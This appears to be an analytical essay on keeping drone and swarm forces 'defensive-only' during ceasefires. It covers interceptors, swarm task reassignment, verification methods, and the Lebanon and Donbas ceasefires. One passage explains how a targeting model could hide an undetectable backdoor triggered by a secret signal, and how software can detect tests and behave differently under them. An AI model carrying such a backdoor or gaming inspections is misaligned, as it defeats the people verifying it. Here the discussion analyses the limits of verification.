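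This restriction does not reduce the crew's reach, so they could still destroy a reconnaissance drone 13 km inside the other side's airspace. Espreso reported that in June 2025 a Ukrainian interceptor brought down a Russian Orlan-10 over Kursk, 33 km behind the front. A reconnaissance drone is not an incoming attack, though in wartime it often precedes one by a few minutes.

Shooting down a reconnaissance drone can also help an attacker. *The Battle for the "Small Sky"* (Yan, 2026) describes a Ukrainian crew that launched a drone to find a target and adjust artillery fire, but had to turn it back because a Russian interceptor had just destroyed another drone nearby. Russia says that Sokol-I interceptor crews in one brigade alone hit several drones a day (Rozouvan, *Russia's Sokol-I interceptor used against Ukraine's Leleka, Blyskavka, Hornet UAVs*). An army that clears the sky this way can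 move troops up without being watched. During a halt, each side would want its own drones to watch for such movements. The most useful restriction is therefore probably a boundary combined with a drones-only rule, which would let each side look across the line from its own airspace. Even then, a crew could hide troops massing on its own side by shooting down drones that crossed the line to look.

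None of this applies to most of the interceptors around Kyiv. A P1-SUN launched there can't reach any border, so a rule could exempt those crews as long as they stayed in the area.

### Aircraft and boats as carriers

Withdrawal distances work only if the drone is launched from the ground. Ukrainian volunteers have mounted P1-SUN and Merops interceptors under the wings of an An-28, a small twin-engined transport that had already shot down 222 drones with its guns. TWZ's *Ukraine's Drone-Hunting An-28 Turboprop Is Now Launching Interceptor Drones* explains that launching from the air gives the interceptor extra height and range, and that the aircraft can patrol for hours. Wild Hornets spent over six months on similar trials with the Sting interceptor, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine launches P1-Sun and Sting interceptor drones from aircraft* (2026).

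An An-28 can cover in two or three minutes the 13 km that took the van 20 minutes. It is easy to see on radar, so the other side would at least know it was coming, and it would be very vulnerable near the front. A rule would have to keep both the aircraft and the ground crews back from the front.

The pilot's location no longer matters much. In April a Ukrainian soldier shot down two Shaheds with Stings he controlled from 500 km away (Konyk, 2026, *Ukrainian soldier downs two Shahed drones using Sting interceptors*). So an agreement that withdrew "crews" by 23 km without mentioning launch points would achieve nothing.

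At sea there is often no agreed line to measure from. Ukraine's military intelligence has put Sting interceptor drones on Magura boats, uncrewed vessels whose earlier versions became known for attacking Russian warships. Rozouvan, in *Wild Hornets' Sting interceptors integrated with MAGURA V11*, counts 18 containers on the newest model and reports that two of them launched Stings in a video released in September. A month later a different boat, the Sargan-3000, used a Sting to destroy a Russian Geran drone (Militarnyi's *Sargan USV Uses Sting Interceptor to Shoot Down Russian Geran Drone* (2026)).

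A picket of these boats off Odesa could stop Shaheds before they reached the city, an almost purely defensive use. The same boats could sail with attack boats and protect them from Russian drones. An observer would learn more about the boat's role from the vessels sailing with it than from the Sting itself, and might not be able to tell what the other 16 containers held.

### Jammers, nets, guns and beams

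Interceptors are only one layer of Ukraine's defence against drones. The other methods differ a good deal on the five questions:

| | Target class | Reach | Trigger | Conversion time | Enabling effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jammers** | Radio links and satellite navigation | From tens of metres to many kilometres | Often none, since crews may leave them on | None | Large: can cover an assault |
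| **Nets** | Whatever flies into them | None | Contact | Not convertible | Keep supply roads open |
| **Guns** | Anything | A kilometre or two from the ground | A gunner's decision | Seconds | Protect troops and convoys |
| **Lasers** | Drones, sensors and eyes | A few kilometres in clear air | An operator or software | Seconds, if the mount can point down | Much like guns |
| **Microwave weapons** | Electronics in the beam | Usually short | An operator or software | Seconds, if the mount can point down | Much like guns |

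A jammer drowns out the signals that a drone needs for control or navigation. Exempting jammers from a halt because they have no warhead would also exempt those used to support attacks. A jammer works as well on an advancing tank as on an ambulance, and a powerful one can cut the other side's radios and ground its reconnaissance drones just before an attack. Its signal also crosses the front line even when no one aims it there. RBC-Ukraine describes interceptor drones that carry jammers to their targets and can often return for another flight. They destroy less than explosive interceptors do, but they can take the jamming deep into the other side's airspace. A halt could limit a jammer's power, frequencies and location, all of which the other side can measure with a receiver.

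Nets, which both armies hang over roads to catch FPV drones, easily pass Jervis's test for a purely defensive weapon. RSIS (2026) notes that covering long highways would be slow and extremely costly, and that pilots fly drones in through holes and entrances to hit the vehicles underneath. A net helps an offensive if the trucks below are carrying shells to the front. Still, nobody has to switch it off, and a halt could encourage both sides to build as many as they liked.

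Guns are at the other extreme, because a heavy machine gun that can hit a Shahed can also hit a person, and no setting will change that. This is harmless to the other side when the gun is on a truck 50 km behind the line, but it becomes a problem when the gun is on an aircraft. Ukrainian F-16s and Mirages have destroyed well over 2,500 Gerans and decoys, according to Bronk's research in Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively*, and the F-16 pilots often use cannon or cheap rockets to save missiles. Yet few people would call an F-16 a defensive weapon. The same article reports that Ukrainian pilots may now break off a planned mission and attack a Russian radar or launcher without waiting for central approval. If that freedom extends to anti-drone patrols, a patrol could turn into an air strike in minutes.

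Lasers and high-power microwave weapons seem to have played little part in Ukraine so far. A laser heats one spot on a drone until a part fails, which takes several seconds and works badly in fog or smoke. It can also damage a camera or an eye, and a 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. A microwave weapon sends out a wider beam that disrupts electronics, so it can stop several drones at once, but it may also disable a friendly drone or a nearby vehicle's radio.

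Both beam weapons have an advantage over guns because a beam doesn't fall back to earth. A manufacturer could fit the mount with a physical stop that keeps it from pointing lower than two degrees above the horizontal. On level ground, the beam would pass about 70 metres over a truck 2 km away and could still hit a Shahed flying at 100 metres. An inspector could check the stop with simple tools. Soldiers beside the weapon would need another defence against FPV drones, which often approach just above the ground.

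## Swarms whose members can change roles

The crew of a single interceptor drone chooses its target, but in a swarm, software assigns the targets and can change a drone's job mid-flight. A defensive-only rule for a swarm therefore has to cover the jobs the software may assign as well as the drones.

### How a swarm divides its work

Most designs repeat the same cycle:

1. The drones share their positions, battery levels and sensor readings, which the software combines into one picture.
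2. The software turns this picture into a list of tasks, such as intercepting a particular drone or watching a road.
3. It scores each drone for each task, usually giving a higher score to a drone that is closer.
4. It assigns the tasks so that the total score is as high as possible.
5. It reassigns them when something changes, for example when the group loses a drone.

A central computer can do all this, but then the swarm depends on one machine and its radio links. Many designers prefer an auction among the drones. Each drone bids for the tasks it could do well, keeps a table of the best bids it has received and passes any changes on to other drones. If it receives a better bid for its task, it gives up that task and bids for another.

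Auctions work well only if the robots' messages get through. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared six ways for robots to divide tasks without a central computer, including two auctions. In 112,500 simulated missions, four robots had to visit ten places between them. When messages were lost, two robots sometimes went to the same place. In a separate test, where the robots had to agree on a plan before setting off, three of the methods became unreliable as the links got worse, while two stayed reliable throughout.

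A lost message could do more harm when it is an order to halt, because a drone that has already won a strike task may then carry out the strike. One precaution would be to make every strike task expire after a few minutes unless the commander renews it.

The assignment method can serve either offense or defense. *Dynamic Decentralized 3D Urban Coverage and Patrol with UAVs* (2024) uses a version of an auction algorithm for city patrols, and *Restricted Airspace Protection using Multi-UAV Spatio-Temporal Multi-Task Allocation* (2020) uses a version of the same algorithm to guard closed airspace. The algorithm could just as easily divide a list of enemy guns among attack drones.

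### Six drones and two defended points

Suppose six drones guard a power station and a bridge about 10 km apart. Drones 1 to 3 circle the power station and drones 4 to 6 circle the bridge. The software scores tasks by a simplified version of a formula from Allen (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*:

- Intercepting an incoming drone is worth 1 point for the first defender and 0.1 for a second.
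- Staying over a defended point is worth 0.5.
- Each kilometre a drone has to fly costs 0.02.

Four attackers appear, three heading for the power station and one for the bridge. The software sends drones 1, 2 and 3 against the first three and drone 4 against the fourth. Drones 5 and 6 stay where they are, because a second defender would add at most 0.1.

Then drone 2 crashes, leaving its attacker free. Drone 5 is 10 km from that attacker and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while drone 6 is 12 km away and scores 0.76. Both scores are higher than the 0.5 for staying, and drone 5 has the higher one, so it goes without anyone having to notice the gap or give an order.

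After the attack, the commander permits one more task, striking a launch site 20 km away across the line. The strike is worth 1 point for each of the first two drones. A drone that goes scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so two idle drones leave their posts to attack the site. If the commander had valued the strike at 0.8, a drone would have scored only 0.4 by going, and every drone would have stayed.

The group is now offensive, but its airframes, explosives, radios and starting positions are the same as before. The drones don't need to recognise a launcher if it stays at known coordinates. The other side's radar operators would see nothing unusual until the two drones set off, and at 300 km/h they would arrive in four minutes.

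### American programmes

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme in 2017 to give small infantry units large teams of robots. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports six field experiments. In the last, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one operator directed 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones, and another directed 174, according to C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*. The swarm of 174 found about 600 planted items in roughly 20 minutes.

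The operators gave the swarms missions, and the software coordinated behaviours such as reconnaissance and area patrol. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* describes how the first swarm scouted mock buildings and shared its findings with other people on the network. Although the programme's name suggests offence, soldiers guarding their own base would want the same behaviours.

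The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023 to supply the drones in quantity. It aimed to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years to deter China. Kathleen Hicks launched the programme as deputy secretary of defense, and *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), which she wrote with Sherman, puts the cost of the first phase at about $1 billion. By June 2025 the armed forces had received hundreds of systems and had thousands more on contract. Hicks and Sherman do not know whether the programme met its goal on time. They are defending their own work, and Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) describes Replicator as "limping along" by 2025.

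Replicator also paid for coordination software. In November 2024 the Pentagon chose three companies to build prototypes for the "automated coordination of swarms of hundreds or thousands" of craft, according to Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024). A second phase of Replicator, for defence against small drones, had its own budget.

In 2025 the two phases went to different organisations, the counter-drone work to a joint task force and the rest to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The Pentagon's research chief said the group was working on larger, one-way attack drones and named counter-drone defence as a separate task (Breaking Defense, 2025). Outsiders could therefore infer something about a drone's purpose from the organisation responsible for it, but this division may not last. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to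 firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command will bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters and should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

Recent American trials have been small. In January 2026 one operator in Florida used three types of armed FPV drone to hit targets almost simultaneously. An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that it was the first armed drone swarm on American soil, but did not say how much of the work the software had divided among the drones. The Pentagon has since asked companies for AI agents that can coordinate the "role assignments" of robots with "minimal operator intervention", though under "meaningful human command" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Under another programme, the Pentagon is seeking software that can assign tasks to almost any make of uncrewed vehicle, but it has not yet published the results (Newsroom America, *Pentagon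 Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026).

### Ukraine and China

The best-documented swarm software in combat comes from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. Crews have used it since April 2024, on more than 100,000 missions according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. A group usually has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The reconnaissance drone maps the route, and the software determines when each bomber attacks, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. The software can also change the plan if a battery runs low (Cherevko, 2025, *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*). People choose the target zone and approve the strikes.

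Swarmer's founder told Defense One (2025) that the software cuts a mission's crew from nine people to three. One operator could control 20 or more drones but in practice controls fewer, mainly because people still have to prepare each drone by hand (Euromaidan Press, *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn*, 2025). Early missions also overloaded the radio network. A Ukrainian specialist quoted in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* still calls the combat swarm "the holy grail".

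Swarmer's software has also changed roles. DroneXL (2025) reports that Ukrainian forces first used it to lay mines and later to strike Russian troops, vehicles and infrastructure. Laying mines in front of one's own trenches is mostly defensive, unlike striking infrastructure. The drones needed different payloads for the two jobs, but the same software could coordinate both.

Chinese demonstrations have involved more drones, but their organisers have published less about them. In 2017 a state-owned electronics company flew 119 fixed-wing drones together. The flight mainly showed that they could keep formation, which is easier than dividing tasks. In 2022 a team at Zhejiang University sent ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest without satellite navigation or an outside computer. Each drone planned its own path and sent it to the others. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported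 a test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones, and said that the drones could divide reconnaissance, decoy and strike roles among themselves. This ability would pose the greatest problem for a halt, but a television report is weak evidence that the drones have it.

### Drone groups against drone groups

Most research on defending against swarms with swarms is still simulated. Allen, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, set 10 to 16 defending drones against 8 to 12 attackers that were trying to reach several protected sites. He compared three ways of assigning targets when the attackers made evasive turns:

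| | Attackers stopped | Trials in which the defenders stopped every attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Each defender takes the nearest attacker** | 80.2% | 14.6% |
| **Software spreads the defenders across the attackers** | 99.0% | 94.6% |
| **Software also plans for the attackers' best responses** | 99.1% | 96.8% |

The simulation favoured the defenders, who were faster than the attackers and at least as numerous. Their coordinator could see everything, and the attackers could not see them. But the first two rows show how much the defence still depended on assignment. A halt that banned automatic reassignment would remove much of what makes a group good at defence, so it would be better to limit the tasks that the software may assign.

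A defense can assign weapons to targets well even if the weapons can't move. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) simulates four fixed weapons protecting three zones against 50 attack drones. A program that had learned by trial and error which drones to prioritize let less damage through than hand-written rules did. Fixed weapons can change targets, as a swarm can, but they can't travel to a launch site 20 km away.

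Other work is less mature. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) reports a sample run in which the defenders caught all ten attackers, but a single run is weak evidence of reliability. *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (2026) presents a swarm that guards a ground vehicle, and leaves simultaneous attackers to future work. If the vehicle is a tank, such a swarm could protect it during an advance, as Trophy does.

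Lockheed Martin's *T-REX Demo* describes a demonstration in which a radar detects a hostile group and the software launches drones that form a barrier in its path. The barrier changes shape as the attackers move. An operator can then switch the drones to a mode in which they lock on to individual aircraft and intercept them.

Herding would be more purely defensive. In a method summarised in *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025), the defenders gather in front of the intruders, form a net-like line and steer them towards a safe area without having to destroy anything. This works only if the intruders avoid collisions, so a Shahed attacking a power station would fly straight through the line.

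### Four hard cases for a defensive-only rule

Phalanx stops firing when its target turns away, but a defensive swarm that copied this rule would be easy to fool. Allen's evasive attackers made sudden turns lasting three to eight seconds, and the longest and sharpest of these would take a drone through more than 180 degrees. A defender that broke off at once would release an attacker that was only dodging. The rule could instead require 30 seconds of steady retreat before a defender breaks off. An attacker flying at 50 metres a second would be 1.5 km further away by then, but a faster defender could still catch it if it resumed its attack. However, this rule would let a reusable bomber escape to collect more bombs.

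Interception beyond the line is more dangerous when both sides have swarms. Suppose sides A and B each let their interceptors meet attackers up to 10 km inside the other's territory. A reconnaissance drone from A strays over the line, and B sends two interceptors, which follow it back across. A's software detects two armed drones approaching a defended point and sends four to meet them, which B's software also classes as an attack. Every launch obeys a defensive-only rule, yet the two swarms could be fighting before an officer on either side understood why. If neither side's interceptors may cross the line, the exchange stops at the line.

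A strike on a launch crew has a defensive purpose, since one crew can launch many drones in a night. But the crew are people on the ground in their own territory, and a swarm allowed to attack them is allowed to carry out ground attacks. The American exemption for defensive weapons would not cover such a strike, because it allows only equipment as targets and requires an attempted attack. A carrier drone, which releases smaller attack drones in flight, is harder to classify. It is an incoming threat while loaded and may be harmless on its way home, but radar cannot show whether it is empty. The simplest solution is to treat it like any other drone, which defenders may destroy only on their own side of the line.

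Reconnaissance is the hardest of these cases because a swarm has to share its sensor readings to work. The same readings that help a defender locate the attackers may also show where they took off, and a commander can pass those coordinates to the artillery. A rule could require the software to delete everything it detects on the ground beyond the line. But then neither side could use its swarm to watch for a build-up of troops, and each might feel less safe during the halt.

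### Remedies and how to check them

People who want to keep a swarm defensive could fix the class of targets it can attack, confine it to an area, build its drones differently from attack drones, or make it run only software that others have approved.

| | How the other side could check | How the owner could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed target class** | Captured drones and the results of strikes | Load new software |
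| **Geographic limit** | Radar tracks | Change the map |
| **Separate hardware** | Inspection of the drones | Fit other parts or bring in other drones |
| **Signed software** | An electronic check of each drone | Replace the chip or use undeclared drones |

A simple rule can limit more complicated software to a fixed class of targets. One of Swarmer's founders says in Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm* that conventional algorithms set "the framework for what the model can and cannot do". Such a rule could reject every ground target, even if the AI model selected one. But the rule works only if targets are labelled correctly, and the owner can replace both the rule and the model.

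Converting an interceptor to ground attack may not take its owner long. SkyFall can remotely update the AI model on a newer version of its P1-SUN interceptor "where the crew is", according to Militarnyi's *P1-SUN Long*. DroneXL reports that the company has also tested software that helps FPV drones aim, using a moving minivan and colleagues posing as Russian soldiers as targets. Nobody has reported the ground-attack software running on an interceptor. But SkyFall already has both, so it has done some of the training that might have delayed a conversion by months.

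Geographic limits are again the easiest to check from outside, but radar operators may miss small drones flying at low altitude, and observers can detect a violation only once it has begun. These limits also require a boundary. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* points out that offence and defence are hard to separate where territorial control is ambiguous, as in many insurgencies.

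Commercial drones provide some evidence about how long software limits last. For years, the Chinese manufacturer DJI programmed its drones not to enter areas such as airports. Hobbyists found ways around these limits, and during the war in Ukraine Russian programmers distributed replacement software that removed them from drones at the front. They did this without the manufacturer's help, which a government could expect for its own weapons.

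Separating the roles in hardware takes longer to undo than separating them in software. Defensive drones could be built without explosives, or with radios that cannot receive tasks from the attack drones' network. Buyers are moving away from this separation, though, because they want one system to run all their platforms. Swarmer designs its software to work with almost any platform, and the Pentagon's new programme has the same aim.

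The most ambitious proposal is to require signed software. The developer runs the program through a function that produces a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the program, and then signs the hash with a secret key. A chip in the drone recalculates the hash at start-up and blocks any program without a valid signature. In a halt, each side could hold one key and the chip could require both signatures, so neither side could load new software alone. The signatures would also have to cover the task list, the scores and the map, because in the example with six drones, the group became offensive without any change to the program.

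Phones and game consoles use such signatures, so the method works against most outsiders. But people with enough time and physical access have broken many of these devices, and a government has unlimited access to its own drones. Its rival would have to trust chips that the government could replace, and would learn nothing about drones that the government never declared. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment meant to confirm the presence of warhead material without revealing secrets, but they never put it into use.

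Reading the software would not prove that a swarm can attack only drones, either. A government that shows its targeting code to an enemy also shows the enemy how to evade it. Much of the behaviour may also be stored in the numerical weights of a neural network, which an inspector can't read like a list of rules. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can hide a backdoor in a model so that no practical test will find it. A recognition model could therefore pass every inspection as one that targets only drones, and still accept a truck as a target when it received a secret signal.

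Tests of behaviour have a better record, if the owner does not control the conditions. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, so regulators approved the cars for years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road, without reading any code. Similarly, watching what a swarm does near the line every day can reveal a breach, but it can't rule out a change the next day.

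### Easier to enforce or easier to undo

Software arguably makes attack and defence easier to separate. A commander who orders 10,000 soldiers to hold their fire must rely on each of them to hear, understand and obey, but could send 10,000 drones a new task list in an evening. The drones that received it would apply it without anger, fatigue or the stress that misled the crew of the *Vincennes*. Software can also record every task it assigns, which would help investigators after an incident.

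The opposing argument relies on the same features. If one message can remove strike tasks from 10,000 drones, another can restore them, and the other side can't see either message. Satellites can detect an army preparing to invade, but most of a swarm's preparation may be finished before the halt begins. Even human approval of strikes may become optional. DroneXL describes it as an ethical choice by the companies and commanders, no longer a technical necessity.

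Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different sides. A government that wants to respect a halt can use software limits to stop its own forces from breaking it by accident, and this alone could prevent many incidents. Its enemy has no reason to trust those limits, and would be more reassured by seeing the drones that can strike ground targets moved to a distant depot, with only fixed weapons and unarmed interceptors left near the line.

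## Ceasefires that forbid offensive operations and allow self-defence

The closest evidence for how a halt of autonomous forces would work comes from ceasefires between human-commanded forces. The parties in Lebanon have relied heavily on the word "offensive" since 2024, while those in eastern Ukraine after 2014 relied more on rules about calibre, distance and flight, which outsiders could check.

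Some of this evidence doesn't apply to machines, which don't shoot out of boredom or revenge and can't ask a superior whether a patrol near the line counts as an attack. But governments ordered many of the strikes that broke these ceasefires, and they could give machines the same orders.

### The Lebanon arrangement of November 2024

Hezbollah, an armed Lebanese group backed by Iran, began firing at Israel in October 2023, and Israel invaded southern Lebanon a year later. The United States and France brokered a ceasefire that took effect on 27 November 2024. In the version printed in The Times of Israel's *Full text* (2024), Lebanon would prevent Hezbollah and other armed groups from carrying out "any operations against Israel", while Israel would not carry out "any offensive military operations" against targets in Lebanon. Both countries kept their "inherent right of self-defense", and no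 clause defines "offensive".

Lebanon's promise is easy to test because any rocket Hezbollah fires at Israel breaks it, whatever the reason. Testing Israel's promise requires deciding whether an air strike was offensive.

Other clauses were more factual. Israel had 60 days to withdraw behind the Blue Line, the boundary the UN drew in 2000. Only Lebanon's official forces could hold weapons between that line and the Litani river, up to about 30 km further north. A US-chaired committee would receive complaints.

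The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Israel would "maintain full freedom of military action" in Lebanon, according to the BBC's *What we know about Israel-Hezbollah ceasefire deal* (2024). Israel's Channel 12 also reported the contents of an American side letter, which The Times of Israel had not seen. According to Channel 12, Israel could act at any time against a breach in southern Lebanon, but elsewhere only if the Lebanese army was unable or unwilling to deal with it. The letter reportedly also let Israel fly reconnaissance over the whole country, provided the aircraft did not break the sound barrier. That condition is easy to check because people on the ground can hear a sonic boom.

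Lebanon's president, Joseph Aoun, said a year later that his country had fully kept the agreement while Israel continued to violate it. *Beyond a Ceasefire*, an academic comparison of the 2024 agreement with the UN resolution that ended the 2006 war, concludes that "self-defence" in the 2024 text remains ambiguous and that people interpret it in several ways.

### Strikes described as self-defence

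Netanyahu gave Israel's interpretation in November 2025, when he said that Hezbollah was trying to rearm and that Israel would exercise its "right to self-defense as stipulated in the ceasefire conditions". The March edition of the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 1701 (2006)* (2026) quotes him and describes the strikes that followed. On 23 November Israel hit a residential building in the suburbs of Beirut and killed Haytham Ali Tabatabai, whom Hezbollah called its top military commander. Lebanon's health ministry counted five dead and 28 injured. Other strikes hit alleged weapons stores and people who Israel said were rebuilding Hezbollah's weapons production.

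A commander rebuilding a rocket force endangers the towns within range. But no rocket was in the air, so an intelligence assessment of what Hezbollah might do later triggered these strikes.

That December, Israel warned that it would strike a building in the village of Yanuh that it said contained Hezbollah infrastructure. Lebanese soldiers had already inspected the building, and they searched it again while UN peacekeepers secured the perimeter. The soldiers reported finding no weapons, and Israel suspended the strike. In January, Israel said it had killed a Hezbollah liaison officer who had passed on warnings about the inspection so that others could move the weapons out. The two armies still disagreed about what had been in the building, but this was a question of fact, and the inspection had at least delayed an attack.

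The peacekeepers belong to the United Nations Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL), which monitors the area south of the Litani with radar, patrols and observation posts. In the first year of the ceasefire, UNIFIL counted more than 7,500 Israeli violations in the air and nearly 2,500 on the ground, according to Truthout (2025). Its monthly count of air violations fell after the ceasefire began but passed 1,000 again in October 2025, the highest since the fighting a year earlier (UNIFIL, 2025). Lebanon had counted 4,229 Israeli violations by mid-November 2025. A month later, Israel put Hezbollah's violations at more than 1,900.

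These totals differ partly because the parties count different things. Three-quarters of the violations UNIFIL counts are flights, which the side letter reportedly allows. Israel could therefore regard those flights as permitted without disputing how many there were.

Two consecutive UN reports cover the last months of the ceasefire and the war that followed. The second is the July 2026 edition of *Implementation of Security Council resolution 1701 (2006)*.

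| UNIFIL's count | 21 October 2025 to 20 February 2026 | 21 February to 20 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trajectories of shells and rockets, south to north** | 242 | 52,514 |
| **Trajectories, north to south** | 0 | 6,929 |
| **Air strikes** | 11 | 2,418 |
| **Violations of Lebanese airspace** | 3,091 | 9,993 |
| **Drones' share of those violations** | 90% | 39% |

UNIFIL's radars miss air-launched missiles and small-arms fire, one recorded trajectory can represent several projectiles, and the peacekeepers see few of the strikes further north. Even so, the zero in the first column means that Israel's weapons would have had almost no targets in those four months under a defensive-only rule. By February 2026 the UN human rights office had verified that Israeli operations had killed at least 134 civilians in Lebanon since the ceasefire began, and it had no reports of casualties in Israel.

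Israel replied that the quiet was deceptive. Its foreign ministry said in January that Hezbollah was "rearming faster than it is being disarmed", and in March Hezbollah attacked with rockets and drones. A strict trigger would have prevented strikes on those weapons until Hezbollah launched them, but fifteen months of strikes had not destroyed them either.

### Self-defence against "planned" attacks

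On 2 March 2026, after the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Hezbollah fired at northern Israel. It called the attack both retaliation and an act "in defense of Lebanon and its people". The next day Israel's defence minister said he had authorised the army to seize more Lebanese territory to stop fire on Israeli border settlements. By April the army had published a map of its "Forward Defense Line", which enclosed about 55 Lebanese villages and extended up to 10 km past the boundary. Each side used "defence" to describe its aims, but the ground campaign was an invasion.

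President Trump announced a ten-day ceasefire from 17 April. Reuters (2026) reported that the State Department said both governments had agreed to the text. In the version printed by L'Orient Today (2026), Israel kept the right to act in self-defence "at any time, against planned, imminent, or ongoing attacks" and, "besides this", would carry out no offensive operations.

Radar can detect an ongoing attack, and a drone's camera can sometimes detect an imminent one, for instance when a crew raises a launcher. A planned attack may exist only in a conversation or a document, so the other side cannot check whether there was one. Adding the word "planned" turned an exception for emergencies into permission to strike whenever intelligence officers believed that somebody was preparing an attack. Within hours, an Israeli drone strike had killed at least one person in southern Lebanon, according to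 the health ministry. Naharnet's *State Dept. says Trump prohibition of Israeli attacks in Lebanon doesn't apply* (2026) reports the American position that Trump's ban on Israeli attacks did not cover self-defence.

Hezbollah was not a formal party to the ceasefire and said its actions would depend "on how developments unfold", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Its leader, Naim Qassem, said that a ceasefire meant a complete and mutual end to hostilities. UNIFIL detected no fire from north to south for four days, and then Hezbollah resumed its attacks. Lebanon's health ministry reported that Israeli operations had killed 4,106 people between the start of the war and 20 June. Nearly two-fifths of them, 1,602 people, were killed after the April ceasefire banned offensive operations.

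Another ceasefire followed on 19 June, and a week later Israel, Lebanon and the United States signed a framework agreement. Article 7, in Naharnet's *Full text of Lebanon-Israel framework agreement* (2026), returns to the "inherent right" of self-defence and drops the word "planned". It adds that no third party may exercise that right for either country, which rules out Hezbollah. The agreement also creates "pilot zones", where the Lebanese army takes over once it has been verified that armed groups have disarmed. The Lebanese army began moving into them on 21 July, and five days later accused Israel of keeping Lebanese soldiers out of some villages, according to Just Security's *The Israel-Lebanon Framework Agreement* (2026); reporters can visit a village to see which army is there.

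Israeli strikes on southern Lebanon have continued. *UNIFIL records 2,840 Israeli artillery shells, 90 airstrikes in southern Lebanon* (Ibrahim, 2026) gives UNIFIL's figures for October, as relayed by Syria's state news agency. On 30 November, Lebanese media reported more strikes in the south and drones over Beirut (Arab News, *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut*, 2026). Israel still occupies large parts of the south. UNIFIL's mandate expires this month with no agreement on a successor (Naharnet, *UN peacekeepers are surrounded by devastation in Israeli-occupied southern Lebanon*, 2026), so the most detailed outside count of the strikes may end too.

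### Calibre and distance in eastern Ukraine

Separatists armed and supported by Russia fought the Ukrainian army in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions from 2014. Agreements signed in Minsk in September 2014 and February 2015 told both sides to pull back their heavy weapons, without asking what the weapons were for. The 2015 text set the width of the empty zone by type of weapon, with each side to withdraw half that distance:

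| | Width of the zone | Each side's share | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Artillery of 100 mm or more** | 50 km | 25 km | 15 to 25 km |
| **Ordinary rocket launchers, such as the Grad** | 70 km | 35 km | 20 km |
| **The largest rocket launchers and Tochka missiles** | 140 km | 70 km | 35 to 120 km |

The distances are based on the range of the weapons. A howitzer with a range of 15 km, parked 25 km back, cannot hit even the front line. The negotiators abandoned this principle for the Tochka missile, which could still land 50 km inside the other side's territory when fired from 70 km back. They adopted the 100 mm threshold that had divided the delegates at Geneva in 1932, probably because a government gives up much less by moving a gun than by scrapping it.

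Rules about distance need an agreed line to measure from, but this ceasefire used two. Ukraine had to measure from the actual front, and the separatists from the line of September 2014, because they had taken more ground since then. The town of Debaltseve was still in Ukrainian hands but almost surrounded. Separatist commanders said the truce did not apply there because the town was inside their territory, and they captured it within days of the ceasefire.

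Monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) kept finding heavy weapons inside the zones. The rule was clear enough for them to identify a howitzer in the wrong place, but they could not make anyone remove it. The monitors also tried to count every explosion, burst and shot, and in 2019 they recorded roughly 300,000 ceasefire violations.

### The measures of July 2020

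In July 2020 negotiators for Ukraine, Russia and the OSCE, with representatives of the separatist areas taking part, agreed on stricter ceasefire orders for both forces. The OSCE's *Press Statement of Special Representative Grau* (2020) lists them in full. From 27 July the orders banned all firing and offensive, reconnaissance and sabotage operations. They also banned flying "any types of aerial vehicles" and placing heavy weapons in or around settlements.

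The negotiators kept the word "offensive" but used a footnote to define an offensive operation as any attempt to change the position of the troops as it stood on the date of the statement, including any forward movement and any "additional engineering improvement of positions". A monitor can check that by comparing an earlier and a later photograph. Under this definition, digging a deeper trench counts as offensive, though most soldiers would call it defensive. The negotiators presumably accepted this because armies on a static front often advance by digging.

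A unit could return fire against an offensive operation only if the sides had tried and failed to stop the operation through a joint coordination centre and the unit's top leadership had ordered it to fire. The leadership also had to report the order to the negotiators. No other order, "including secret ones", could override the measures.

Read literally, the text provides no procedure for returning fire when a gun shells a village from its existing position. The shelling breaks the ban on firing, but it is not an "offensive operation" because it changes nobody's position. The text also makes no exception for air defence. A commander could accept that in 2020, because most drones over the trenches were scouts, but few would accept it now that a small drone can destroy a vehicle.

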